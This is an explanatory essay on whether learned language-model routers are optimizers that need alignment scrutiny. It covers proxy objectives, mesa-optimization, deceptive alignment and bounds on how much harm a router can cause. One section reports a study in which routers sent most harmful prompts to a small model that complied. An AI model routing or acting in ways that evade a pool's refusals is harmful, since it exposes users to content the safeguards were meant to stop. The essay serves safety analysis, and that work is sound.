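# Whether a learned language-model router is an optimizer that needs alignment scrutiny

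## What a learned router is and why its alignment is disputed

A learned router is a trained component that picks which of several language models will answer each request. The K models it can choose from are the model pool, and the company or team that runs the router and sets its objective is the operator. Routers exist because models differ greatly in price. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) motivated an early router with the prices of two Anthropic models: a million tokens (word fragments) of output cost 75 dollars from Claude 3 Opus and 1.25 dollars from Claude 3 Haiku. An operator who sends every request to the expensive model pays sixty times as much per output token, even for requests the cheap one would have handled, but using only the cheap model gives poor answers to the hard requests.

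Designers train a router towards a numerical target, which may differ from what users or the operator want. People disagree about whether this makes the router an alignment problem. The practical question is whether it needs alignment scrutiny, which means examining what outcomes training selects it to produce, in addition to testing its average accuracy.

### From request to model

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a router chooses between a small model that costs 0.2 cents per request and a large one that costs 4 cents. A programmer asks why a test fails only some of the time. Before either model runs, the router turns the request into features, usually an embedding (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another), sometimes with labels such as "debugging". A predictor uses these features to estimate how good each model's answer would be on a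 scale from 0 to 1, say 0.45 for the small model and 0.80 for the large. The predictor can be very simple. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that looks up the most similar past requests and averages how well each model did on them. Cost is easier to predict. The router counts the tokens in the request, assumes an answer of average length, and multiplies by the price.

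The standard rule then picks the model i with the highest value of

predicted quality(i) − λ × predicted cost(i)

where λ, the cost weight, is the number that sets how much predicted quality the router gives up to save one unit of cost. Put λ at 0.05, with cost in cents. The small model scores 0.45 − 0.01 = 0.44 and the large one 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the request goes to the large model. A request to rename a variable, with predicted qualities of 0.92 and 0.95, comes out at 0.91 against 0.75 and goes to the small model. Now let the operator double λ to 0.10. The failing test scores 0.43 on the small model and 0.40 on the large, and the small model gets it. The predictions are the same as before. Only the operator's setting has moved.

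Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) proved in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* that this rule is optimal. For any average budget, there is a value of λ at which the rule, with a suitable random choice between tied models, yields the highest expected quality of any routing strategy within that budget. Jitkrittum and colleagues reach the same rule by minimizing expected loss plus λ times cost. At λ = 0, the rule ignores cost and always picks the model with the highest estimated quality. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy fails if the quality estimates are wrong.

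A cascade, by contrast, runs the small model first, checks the answer, and calls the large model only if the answer looks inadequate. It can therefore judge a finished answer, whereas a router has to predict the quality of answers before they are written. But escalation duplicates work, so escalating the failing test would cost 4.2 cents, including the small model's wasted attempt. Dekoninck and colleagues also built a hybrid that can start with any model in the pool and reroute after each answer. Production systems often mix routing and cascading.

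### Four types of router

Routers differ in what they learn from and whether they keep learning. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes examples of all four types in the table.

| Type | What it receives | What it chooses | What rewards it | Change after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen threshold classifier | The request | Cheap or expensive model, by comparing one score with a cutoff | Matching recorded labels, such as which answer people preferred | None until the operator retrains it |
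| Frozen predictor that picks the highest score | The request, often with data about each model | One of K models | Accurate forecasts of each model's quality | None in the predictor, though the pool may change |
| Online bandit router | The request, plus feedback on its earlier choices | One of K models | The result of the model it chose, and of no other | Continual |
| Router trained by reinforcement learning to act over several turns | The request and the answers gathered so far | Which model to call next, or whether to stop | A score for the whole episode, often less the cost | Usually none, since the learning happens in training |

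RouteLLM, the framework of Ong and colleagues, is a clear example of a frozen threshold classifier. Its basic training data are some 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The router sees only the request and which model won, not the answers, and learns to predict the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one. The operator sets a threshold α, and a request goes to the strong model if this probability is at or above α. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) equates α with the cutoff that λ produces. The two correspond because, with two models, the standard rule chooses the large one whenever its predicted advantage exceeds λ times the price difference, which is 0.05 × 3.8 = 0.19 in the worked example.

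The routers did well where the test requests resembled their training data. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the best router recovered half the quality gap between the open model Mixtral and GPT-4 while sending 13% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 49% for random assignment. That router had also trained on comparisons judged by GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, routers trained only on Arena votes did about as well as random assignment, and adding roughly 1,500 exam questions with known answers to the training data clearly improved their results.

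Frozen predictors extend the method to larger pools of models. IRT-Router, which borrows its statistics from educational testing, estimates each model's chance of answering correctly, combines that with the model's cost, and picks the model with the highest score. A bandit router keeps adjusting in use. It is a contextual bandit, a learner that receives a request, chooses one option and observes only that option's reward. MixLLM updates from users' yes-or-no feedback, and Bae and colleagues treat a resubmitted request as a sign of dissatisfaction.

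Router-R1, an example of the last type, is itself a language model with about three billion parameters. It alternates between reasoning in text and calling models from the pool, up to four times per request, and builds an answer from what they return. xRouter can also answer the request itself.

### Routers in ordinary use

As of late 2026, routers are standard commercial products. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August 2025. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (2026) describes a service that chooses among more than 40 models. For each request, it filters out models that lack a needed capability, such as image input, then ranks the rest and picks one according to a mode the customer sets (quality, cost or a balance). It may also keep a conversation on one model while that model's cache is likely to be warm, provided quality doesn't suffer.

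The modes are a variant of the standard rule. According to Microsoft, in the version dated November 2025, Balanced mode picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is within a small band of the best, for example 1 to 2%, and Cost mode uses a wider band of 5 to 6%. The failing test from the worked example would go to the large model in every mode, because the small one falls far short. The renaming request, with a gap of about 3%, would go to the large model in Balanced mode and the small one in Cost mode. A band limits how much quality any one request can lose, whereas under the λ rule a large enough price difference can outweigh any loss.

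The pool of models behind Microsoft's router is "frozen" only within a version. A new version brings new models, and InfoQ (2026), a software news site, noted that customers get the update unless they opt out. Most probably have not opted out.

Cloudflare launched a competing router on 30 September. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that weighs expected output quality against token costs. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026), it scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost. InfoQ also reported that practitioners questioned how well the "stakes" score holds up over a long agent session.

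### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Logs don't record whether an answer was good for the person who asked. Designers therefore have to train on a proxy objective, a target they can measure from the logs in place of what users or the operator want.

The makers of the coding tool Cursor, whose router launched in July 2026, are unusually open about their proxy. In *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, O'Keefe and Volkov explain that they judge a model's performance by what the user does next. Moving on to a new task counts strongly in the model's favour, and correcting the agent counts strongly against it. They trained a predictor called Compass on this signal. The router sends turns that Compass scores as easy to an inexpensive model, and the rest to whichever frontier model has the best record on that kind of work, within a budget. Compass predicts its target well. The turns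 it rated most likely to succeed drew a positive signal 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those it rated least likely.

It's a sensible signal, but a programmer moves on both when the code is right and when it has a bug nobody has noticed yet, and the two cases look the same in the data.

The price of a single request is also an imperfect proxy for cost. In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, the developer Eisele (2026) points out that repeated explanations and corrections can cancel out a cheaper model's savings and take up the user's time. Eisele would instead compare what it costs to reach an acceptable change.

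Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people use it as a target. Suppose two models fix the same share of bugs, but one writes confident summaries that discourage checking. Users correct it less, so it scores higher on satisfaction, and a router that selects for satisfaction sends it more work. Measured satisfaction rises, and so does the number of unnoticed bugs. Goodhart pressure is the tendency of optimization to widen this gap between a proxy and what it is meant to measure.

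On exam questions, RouteLLM's router predicted its own target poorly, and better data helped. Goodhart pressure is a different problem because it affects routers that predict their targets well. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't protect against it and can even accompany more harm.

### The two positions

The case for scrutiny is that a router adds a target that the safety tests of the individual models didn't cover, something like "the cheapest answer that the user won't complain about". Because the router applies this target to every request, a bias too small to notice in one conversation can affect the whole service. Cursor handles hundreds of millions of coding requests a week, so if a router made the responses to one in a thousand of them worse, that would be hundreds of thousands of requests. Models also differ in how readily they refuse, admit doubt or check their work, and the router's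 score doesn't include these differences unless someone measures them. A router can therefore change how careful a service is without anyone choosing to, even though each model still passes its own tests. Retraining makes this worse if the router's past choices helped produce the data, and O'Keefe and Volkov want their router to learn from production outcomes and update continuously.

On the other view, a router is just a sorting device, and the argument above describes it in terms meant for agents. An ordinary router outputs one name from a short list, so it cannot write a sentence, call a tool or produce an answer that no approved model would have given. The most harm it can do to a request is to pick the worst model in the pool for it. It also has little capacity for a hidden aim. Microsoft describes its router as a lightweight model that is "not an LLM itself", and one of RouteLLM's versions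 handled a million requests for $3.32. Such a router is also myopic, meaning that training credits it only for the immediate result of each choice and not for effects on later requests, so it gains nothing by giving a worse answer now to score better later.

Proxies were in use before routers. About 60% of Cursor's developers had been using a single model for nearly everything, and choosing a model by habit or reputation also relies on a proxy, probably a cruder one than a router's. Spam filters and search rankings optimize proxies too. If that were enough to call for alignment scrutiny, nearly all software would need it.

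Much of the dispute depends on facts that an operator can look up. The sceptical view is stronger when the pool is small and its models behave alike, when the training labels come from checked answers, when the router stays frozen between releases, and when it outputs only a model's name. The case for scrutiny is stronger when the pool mixes models with different safeguards, when the reward comes from users' reactions, when the router learns from traffic it has directed, or when it earns credit over several turns and writes the requests that other models receive. Who set λ also matters, because a router that sends hard requests to a weak model may be working exactly as configured.

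A real product can have features that support both sides of the dispute. Cursor's router picks from a short list of models and does not yet update continuously, as a sceptic would want. But its training signal is users' behaviour, and its developers choose among versions by testing them on live traffic for user satisfaction and cost.

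## Deciding in what sense a router is an optimizer

The claim that a router optimizes user satisfaction can mean three things. It can mean that training adjusted the router until its choices scored well on satisfaction, as a manufacturer adjusts a bottle cap until it seals. It can mean that the router itself searches through the options for each request and picks the one with the highest expected satisfaction. Or it can mean that the router, its users and their feedback, taken together, tend towards high satisfaction and return to it after a disturbance.

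Training has optimized every learned router. Whether a particular router also searches or steers depends on its design, and people in this dispute often switch between these meanings of "optimizer". A dictionary won't settle the dispute. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, says people feel they know optimization when they see it but have struggled to define it exactly. The page lists "trivial optimization" among the difficult cases, and picking the best of ten models is arguably an example.

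### Judging by results

By the simplest test, a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or acted at random. RouteLLM's routers pass this test on open-ended questions, but those trained only on Arena votes fail it on exam questions.

This test counts too many things as optimizers, as *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argued. A bottle keeps far more of its water with a cap than without one, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. Filan's stronger example is the liver. A person without a liver couldn't earn money, so the liver greatly affects its owner's bank balance, but it seems wrong to say that it optimizes the balance. It's easy to make the same mistake about routers. Every request passes through the router, so revenue, customer retention and safety might all suffer if it broke,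 and by this test it would be optimizing all three.

The test also misses real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts a thought experiment from the debate on moral responsibility, in which someone acts on purpose although a backup would have ensured the same result. The test would likewise miss an optimizing router with an equally good standby, because switching the router off would change nothing, whatever the router computes.

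*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quantifies the comparison with chance. The calculation ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that fraction. Hitting the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes therefore takes 10 bits. Yudkowsky added the condition that no simpler description should explain the outcome equally well. This excludes trivial cases such as a coin that always lands heads, because saying that the coin wants to land heads adds nothing to the explanation.

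Training can produce a router that makes the same choice for every request. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that chooses among ten models and ranked second on RouterArena, a public benchmark, in May 2026. When the team fitted a version with no information about the request, it sent everything to one model, DeepSeek-chat. Training had optimized this version too, but the rule "always DeepSeek-chat" describes it completely. That fixed choice scored 70.3 on the benchmark, less than two points below the submitted router, so a respectable score is weak evidence that a router is optimizing request by request.

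A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts and mostly reflects the size of the space. For example, adding 90 useless models to a router's pool of ten raises the score for picking the same best model by 3.3 bits.

### Search inside the router

Filan wanted a definition that referred to a system's internal workings, so that someone could check a program for optimization before running it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach, defining an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap runs no search, and image classifiers generally don't either, although training has optimized them to make few errors. A frozen threshold classifier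 isn't an optimizer under this definition either, because it only computes one probability and compares it with a cutoff.

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with search that nobody programmed. Training, which they call the base optimizer, improves a model against a base objective. If the resulting model runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), and the objective it searches with is its mesa-objective. Programmers set the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to do well in training. Suppose an agent is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to find doors or to find red things, and its behaviour in those mazes won't reveal which. A mismatch between the mesa-objective and the base objective is an inner alignment problem, while a mismatch between the base objective and what the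 programmers intended is an outer alignment problem.

Their paper includes a toy model of when training would produce such a search. Training has P bits of optimization to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Producing a model that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits, and training has to spread the remainder over all N situations. It then favours the x that maximizes

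(P − f(x)) / N + x

When a system must handle many kinds of situation, training can devote less optimization to each, which favors producing a system that does its own search. Requests to a router are certainly varied. But a router that only picks one of ten models can use at most about 3.3 bits of search per request, so the pressure to produce a router that searches is weak.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to be more likely in models with large capacity and the ability to refer back to their earlier steps. Lightweight routers have little of either, but *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) has a good deal of both. Its own text serves as working memory, and its instructions require it to reason before each call about which model is most suitable. Of the four router types, this is the one in which training is most likely to produce a mesa-optimizer.

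We can't tell from a router's written reasoning whether its weights contain an objective, or what that objective might be. The reward that Zhang and colleagues used shows only the base objective: a point for an answer that exactly matches the reference, a penalty for malformed output, and a cost term that they set to zero in their main experiments.

### The router that takes the highest score

A frozen predictor that picks the highest score, such as OrcaRouter's frozen mode, is an awkward case. It turns a request into 424 numbers, uses a separate set of learned weights for each of ten models to predict that model's reward, and outputs the name of the model with the highest prediction. The reward is a quality score minus penalties for cost, delay and failures, and the operator can set the weight of each (by default 1.0 for quality, 0.4 for cost and 0.3 for delay).

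This router meets every part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer because it checks all its possible outputs for the one that scores best on an explicit objective. The definition is broad enough to also cover a program that prints the warmest of ten cities.

The router is therefore an optimizer, but not a mesa-optimizer in the sense that worried them, because engineers wrote the search and training only fitted the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues call this arrangement hard-coded optimization and see an advantage in it. Training selects the predictor for accuracy, even where an inaccurate prediction would lead to a better choice, which removes some of the ways a hidden objective could arise. But they warn that training data don't fully determine a learned objective on unfamiliar inputs. So the operator wrote only part of the router's objective. The operator chose the weights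 and the grader, but the estimate of how well each model will do on a given request was learned from data. On a kind of request the data never covered, the search still picks the model with the highest estimate, even though that estimate may be unreliable.

The definition has an odder consequence when the pool has only two models, because the highest-score rule then reduces to a cutoff. A router that scores both models and takes the maximum will make the same choice on every request as one that applies the cutoff, yet only the first is an optimizer by the definition. Hubinger and colleagues accept this sort of result because they define optimization as a property of the algorithm, not of its behaviour. They had a good reason to look at the algorithm, since a system that searches can adapt at once to situations its training never covered, and so can competently pursue a wrong objective there.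 A search over ten fixed names can do little of this because it can never find an eleventh option. The highest-score router therefore meets the definition but mostly lacks the feature that made the definition useful for safety.

### Selection, control and steering

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent, unsafe behaviour they fear. Demski (2019) develops this point in *Selection vs Control*. Selection optimizers can try many candidates, get feedback on each, and are judged only by the final one. Control optimizers, such as heat-seeking missiles, get a single run in which every move counts. Thermostats, plants and (probably) guided missiles do not search, yet a plant achieves complicated ends in complicated surroundings. Demski thinks a controller that does not search could be severely misaligned, though not through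 an explicitly planned betrayal.

In these terms, a threshold classifier resembles a filter, the weakest kind of selection. The highest-score router is at the opposite extreme, where evaluating an option takes so little computation that the router can check them all. But it checks only predictions about answers, while users experience the consequences of the actual answers. Demski notes that a search inside a model of the world can do only as well as that model allows.

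Demski considers the bandit problem a borderline case but classifies it as control, because every trial has a real result. OrcaRouter's continued-update mode is an example. It adds to each model's predicted reward a bonus that is larger when the router has little data on how that model handles similar requests. Some users therefore get a particular model partly because the router's estimate for it is uncertain. This method is a version of the UCB algorithm. In the comments on Filan's bottle-cap post, one person argued that things look like optimizers only to people who don't understand how they work. A reply gave UCB as a counterexample, since it still looks like an optimization algorithm to someone who understands it completely.

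Demski never found a sharp criterion for separating selection from control. Evolution, for example, is plainly selection but runs live, as control does. He ends the essay by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimization by the behavior of a whole physical system rather than by its internals. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. For example, a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess still arrives at the right answer if someone overwrites the guess halfway through. A bottle cap isn't an optimizing system, because water that gets out doesn't come back. Neither is a network that identifies faces in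 a single pass. By the same reasoning, a frozen router isn't one either, because if someone corrupts its weights, they stay corrupted.

An online bandit router behaves more like the square-root program. If someone corrupts OrcaRouter's record for one model in continued-update mode, each new reward from that model moves the estimate back towards the true value. But OrcaRouter updates only the chosen model's record, so an estimate that is too low can persist until the exploration bonus leads the router to send that model some requests. OrcaRouter also weights old and new evidence equally, so the correction takes longer as the history grows.

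Rewording a request is also a disturbance, and it changed OrcaRouter's choice for 16.7% of paraphrased prompts. Flint allows a disturbed system to end up in a different target state, so these changes need not be a failure of robustness. Bao and colleagues attribute most of them to near-ties between the top models, and switching between two models that would answer equally well is harmless. A simple tie-breaking rule cut the rate to 2.4% and lowered the benchmark score by about 0.9 points.

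Router-R1 can correct itself over a much shorter span. If one model returns nonsense, Router-R1 can send the question to another before answering, so it may qualify as a weak optimizing system that lasts for one request.

Flint's test has odd results of its own. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley passes, but a program that finds a minimum in one algebraic step seems to fail because it has no path to disturb, although most people would say it optimizes. The highest-score router is in much the same position as that program. Flint would also question singling out the router. In response to the liver example, Flint argues that people should ask whether the whole system is an optimizing system, because there may be no part that does the optimizing. A frozen router and an operator who watches its results and retrains it together form such a system, even though the router never corrects itself.

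### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To compute it, choose a candidate goal. For every level of success at that goal, work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. Then find which of these behaviours best predicts what the system actually does, and measure how much better it predicts than a uniform guess:

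MEG = max E[ Σ ( log p(choice) − log(1/number of options) ) ]

Here p is the probability that the candidate behaviour assigns to each choice, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and the maximum is over candidate behaviours. In the paper's example, a mouse goes left or right and finds the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69. The same arithmetic applies to a router that picks the better of two models 80% of the time, provided each model is better equally often.

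The result depends heavily on which goal is tested. Any deterministic router gets the maximum score for the trivial goal of making the choices it makes, so the goal has to concern something outside the router, such as whether the answer was correct. The measure also ignores direction, so a router that always picks the worst model scores as high on quality as one that always picks the best. A low score doesn't prove that the router has no goal, because a router that selects for users who don't complain could score low on correctness, and its goal would be missed if nobody tested for complaints.

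MacDermott and colleagues also found that optimal behaviour scored lower as the goal became easier to reach. If nine of the ten models would get a request right, we can learn little about the router from a correct answer.

Computing the score requires knowing what other choices would have led to. This is a serious obstacle for most systems, but less so for a one-shot router. Bao and colleagues ran all ten of their models on 5,000 prompts, and an operator with a similar table of results could compute the score for any goal the table records.

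Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such a score can ever be objective. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and since the mouse ends up there whichever way it turns, purposeful and random movement look alike. Purposeful and random routing would also look alike if all the models in the pool were equally good. They also point out that one pattern of behaviour can fit a coarse goal and several finer ones. A router's choices might fit "correct answers", "answers users accept" and "cheap answers users accept" about equally well. In their view, the score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. This is less of a problem for someone assessing a router, who mainly needs to know which of a few named goals best fits its choices. To find out, they would need to test the router on requests where those goals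 favour different models.

### Verdicts by router type

| Test | Frozen threshold classifier | Frozen predictor that picks the highest score | Online bandit router | Router trained by reinforcement learning over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than absence or chance | Yes, on requests like its training data | Yes, if its predictions beat chance | Usually, once it has enough feedback | Yes, if it beats random calls |
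| Internal search for a high score | No: one score and one cutoff | Yes, literally, but engineers wrote the search | Yes: it searches the pool and keeps refitting its estimates | Open: it reasons about models, but any objective is in its weights |
| Selection or control | A filter, the weakest selection | Selection among predictions | Control: every trial is a real answer | Control, perhaps with selection inside |
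| Robust movement to a target | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, together with its feedback | Weakly, within one request |
| Optimization power | Very little: two options | Little: one short list | Little per request, though learning persists | More: several calls, and it writes the queries |
| Goal-directedness (MEG) | Low ceiling, one choice between two | Higher ceiling, which it reaches only if its predictions are right | Lower while it explores | Highest ceiling, because decisions add up |

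### How much the label settles

A router can fail the test for internal search and still need alignment scrutiny. In the two-model case, the version that takes the maximum and the version with a cutoff make the same choices, so if the first needs scrutiny because its labels come from users' reactions, the second needs it just as much. An outer alignment problem doesn't depend on search, because the base objective can be wrong whatever kind of model the training produces.

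If a router does not perform a search, it has no mesa-objective, so an assessor can skip the checks for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal.

Classifying a router as an optimizer doesn't imply that it is dangerous, either. The square-root program is an optimizer by almost any definition, and it is harmless. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly worried about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. The highest-score router only searches a list that its operator wrote.

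Sceptics who call a router a mere classifier are defining an optimizer as something that searches internally. By that definition they are right about the threshold classifier but wrong about a router that picks the highest of ten scores. For that router, they could argue more convincingly from Yudkowsky's measure that a list of ten leaves little room for optimization. People who want more scrutiny rely on what training selected the router for, and on something like Flint's view of the whole system, in which the router, its users and retraining together move towards a proxy. Neither argument requires the router to search. Both sides can therefore be right about the same frozen router, but they still have to settle how good the proxy is and how much harm a choice among ten models can do.

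The bandit router is a harder case for sceptics, because the part that learns and corrects itself is in the router's own code. The dispute over Router-R1 is a factual one about whether training has put an objective into the weights. Settling it would require examining the weights, or testing the router on requests where the likely objectives conflict, as they would in the maze with a blue door.

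## Bounding the selection a router can exert

The sceptics' point that a short list of models leaves little room for optimization can be made exact. Selection pressure is how far a chooser shifts outcomes from a stated baseline, measured in bits or nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a router outputs only a model's name, simple algebra gives a low upper bound on this pressure, however the router was trained. The bound limits how much the router can change the answers, but not how bad the changed answers can be.

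### The log K bound

Take a single request. Let r(i) be the probability that the router picks model i, and p(i, y) the probability that model i then writes the answer y. The user's answer comes from a mixture of the pool's models:

routed(y) = Σ r(i) × p(i, y)

A natural baseline is uniform routing, which picks each of the K models equally often:

uniform(y) = (1/K) × Σ p(i, y)

No r(i) is larger than 1, so routed(y) is at most Σ p(i, y), which is K times uniform(y). Routing therefore makes no answer more than K times as likely as a random choice of model would. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is the average of log(routed(y) / uniform(y)) over the answers the router delivers. The ratio never exceeds K, so

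KL(routed ‖ uniform) ≤ log K

This is 1 bit for two models, 3.32 bits for ten, and 5.32 bits for 40, which is about the size of Microsoft's pool.

A router reaches the bound only if it always picks the same model for the request and no other model in the pool would give that model's answers. If all ten models answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, the divergence is zero whichever one the router picks. So the bound is loosest for pools of similar models, where the router's choice has the least effect on the answer.

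### How this compares with best-of-n sampling

The number can be compared with best-of-n sampling, a familiar kind of selection in which a system draws n answers from one model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the divergence between the result and the model's ordinary output is at most ln n − (n−1)/n nats, a formula researchers had long quoted as exact. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the system draws, while the formula grows without limit.

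A ten-model router can exert at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats (3.32 bits), of selection. By the best-of-n formula, this is equivalent to keeping the best of about 26 drafts, which is a fair amount of selection and not negligible. For a two-model router, the equivalent n is about 4.

But the two methods use their bits differently. Best-of-n chooses among finished answers, so it can pick one that the model rarely gives. If a harmful answer appears once in a thousand samples and the scorer ranks it highest, best-of-26 returns it about 2.6% of the time. If every model in a pool gives that answer at that same one-in-a-thousand rate, no router that outputs only a model's name can raise the rate. A router can, however, switch to a model that gives the harmful answer routinely, which best-of-n on a single well-behaved model can't do.

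### The choice of baseline

All these figures use uniform routing as the baseline, but hardly any operators route uniformly. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post comparing several proposed measures, starts by assuming a default distribution over outcomes, which can represent what would happen if nobody acted or if somebody took a default action. For a router, the obvious default is however the operator assigned queries before adopting it.

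If the baseline sends a share b(i) of requests to model i, the same algebra gives a ceiling of log(1/b), where b is the smallest share. For example, if an operator used to send 99% of requests to a well-guarded model and 1% to a cheap one, a router that picks the cheap model can exert up to log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, of selection, even with only two models in the pool. If the operator never used the cheap model before, b is zero and there is no ceiling.

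That last case is common, since many operators adopt a router to add cheaper models. The router can then return answers that the old system would never have given. It would be odd to credit this to optimization by the router, because the operator made those answers possible by adding a model to the pool, and choosing between the two models at random would also produce them.

### A bound on harm

A similar argument bounds harm directly. Let h(i) be the chance that model i gives a bad answer to a particular request. The router's chance of a bad answer is Σ r(i) × h(i), a weighted average of the models' rates, so it can't exceed the worst model's rate for that request. It also can't exceed Σ h(i), which is K times the rate under uniform routing.

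Suppose that, on some kind of request, one model gives unsafe answers 1% of the time and the other 40%. The table shows this pair and a pool of ten models, nine at 1% and one at 40%.

| Pool | Uniform routing | K times uniform | Worst a router can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 40% | 20.5% | 41% | 40% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 40% | 4.9% | 49% | 40% |

In the two-model pool, the worst router's unsafe rate is roughly double that of choosing a model by coin toss and 40 times that of always using the safer model. The second comparison is the relevant one for an operator who switches from the safer model to a router.

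The example also shows that bits are a poor measure of harm. If we record only whether each answer is safe, a router that always picks the worse of the two models diverges from uniform routing by only 0.14 bits, a seventh of the one-bit ceiling. Yet it raises the unsafe rate from 20.5% to 40%.

For a single request, the worst-model bound is at least as tight as the K-fold bound. The K-fold bound becomes useful when the operator knows only each model's average rate. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers to 10% of requests, but to different requests. A router that always chose the model about to fail would be unsafe on 20% of requests, twice either model's rate. So a router's average can be higher than any model's average on a safety report, even though the router is no worse than the worst model on each request. Ten models that each average 2% could make a system that averages as much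 as 20%.

Jessica Taylor proved a bound of the same form for quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the top fraction of a baseline set of actions instead of always taking the best one. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% does on average at most ten times as much harm as following the baseline. The bound holds because choosing from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, as Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. Picking one model out of ten is the case q = 0.1.

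Carey also worked out when the guarantee fails, and two of the conditions matter for routers. One is the zero-share case, where a strategy ever takes an action that the baseline never takes. The baseline's good record then guarantees nothing about the strategy. For a router, the only limit left is the new model's own failure rate.

The K-fold bound also requires the operator to count something that can't be negative, such as the rate of bad answers. It fails for a net score, in which unmeasured benefits can cancel unmeasured harms. If one model does users 10 units of unmeasured good and another does them 10 units of unmeasured harm, uniform routing averages zero, so the bound is also zero. But a router that always picks the second model does users 10 units of harm. An operator should therefore apply the bound to unsafe answers or undetected bugs, not to an overall measure of user welfare.

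### When one bit is enough

The harm bound is reassuring only if the worst model in the pool is acceptable. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested a case in which it was not. They gave 50 harmful prompts to three open-source routers built with RouteLLM, each choosing between GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B. When asked plainly, GPT-4o refused every prompt and Mistral complied with every one. The study also covered two commercial routers from Amazon, each choosing between a smaller and a larger model from the same developer.

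| Router | Harmful prompts sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (open source) | 4% |
| BERT classifier (open source) | 8% |
| Language-model classifier (open source) | 48% |
| Amazon, Meta models | 69.3% |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 10% |
| Random choice | 50% |

With the first router, about 96% of the harmful prompts would have reached a model that complied, compared with 50% under random routing and 100% under the worst possible router. The router therefore exerted almost all of the one bit of selection available to it, and it did so toward the model that complied. Nothing suggests that anyone intended this or that the router represented harm at all. It had learned to estimate which requests needed the stronger model, and requests for harmful content scored low.

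The share of traffic sent to each model wouldn't have revealed the problem. The same router sent almost every easy coding problem to GPT-4o, including ones the small model could handle just as well. Kassem and colleagues concluded that these routers sorted by topic more than by difficulty. Harmful requests are also a kind of topic, so a router that sorts this way can send them all to one model while the overall split looks balanced.

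The result is limited because the test used just fifty prompts, the models are old, and Kassem and colleagues measured compliance only for GPT-4o and Mistral. The Amazon router that sent 90% of harmful prompts to the smaller Anthropic model may have done little damage if that model refused them too. The router for Meta's models did better than chance. The danger came from combining a topic-driven router with a pool of models that differed enormously in safety.

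Large differences in safety also appear in bigger pools. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, October 2026) used the published results of 44 models on 393 harmful requests. Picking a model at random gave a harmful answer 33.6% of the time, and always using the safest model gave one 3.3% of the time. With an average this high, the K-fold bound is useless because it allows a harmful-answer rate of 100% even for a pool of three. An operator with such a pool needs the individual models' rates.

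Bhatti and Vaddina also trained routers to reduce harm by predicting from the request how likely each model was to answer harmfully and picking the least likely. On the full pool, routing this way led to harmful answers 8.4% of the time, far better than chance but worse than always using the safest model, although they identified that model with hindsight.

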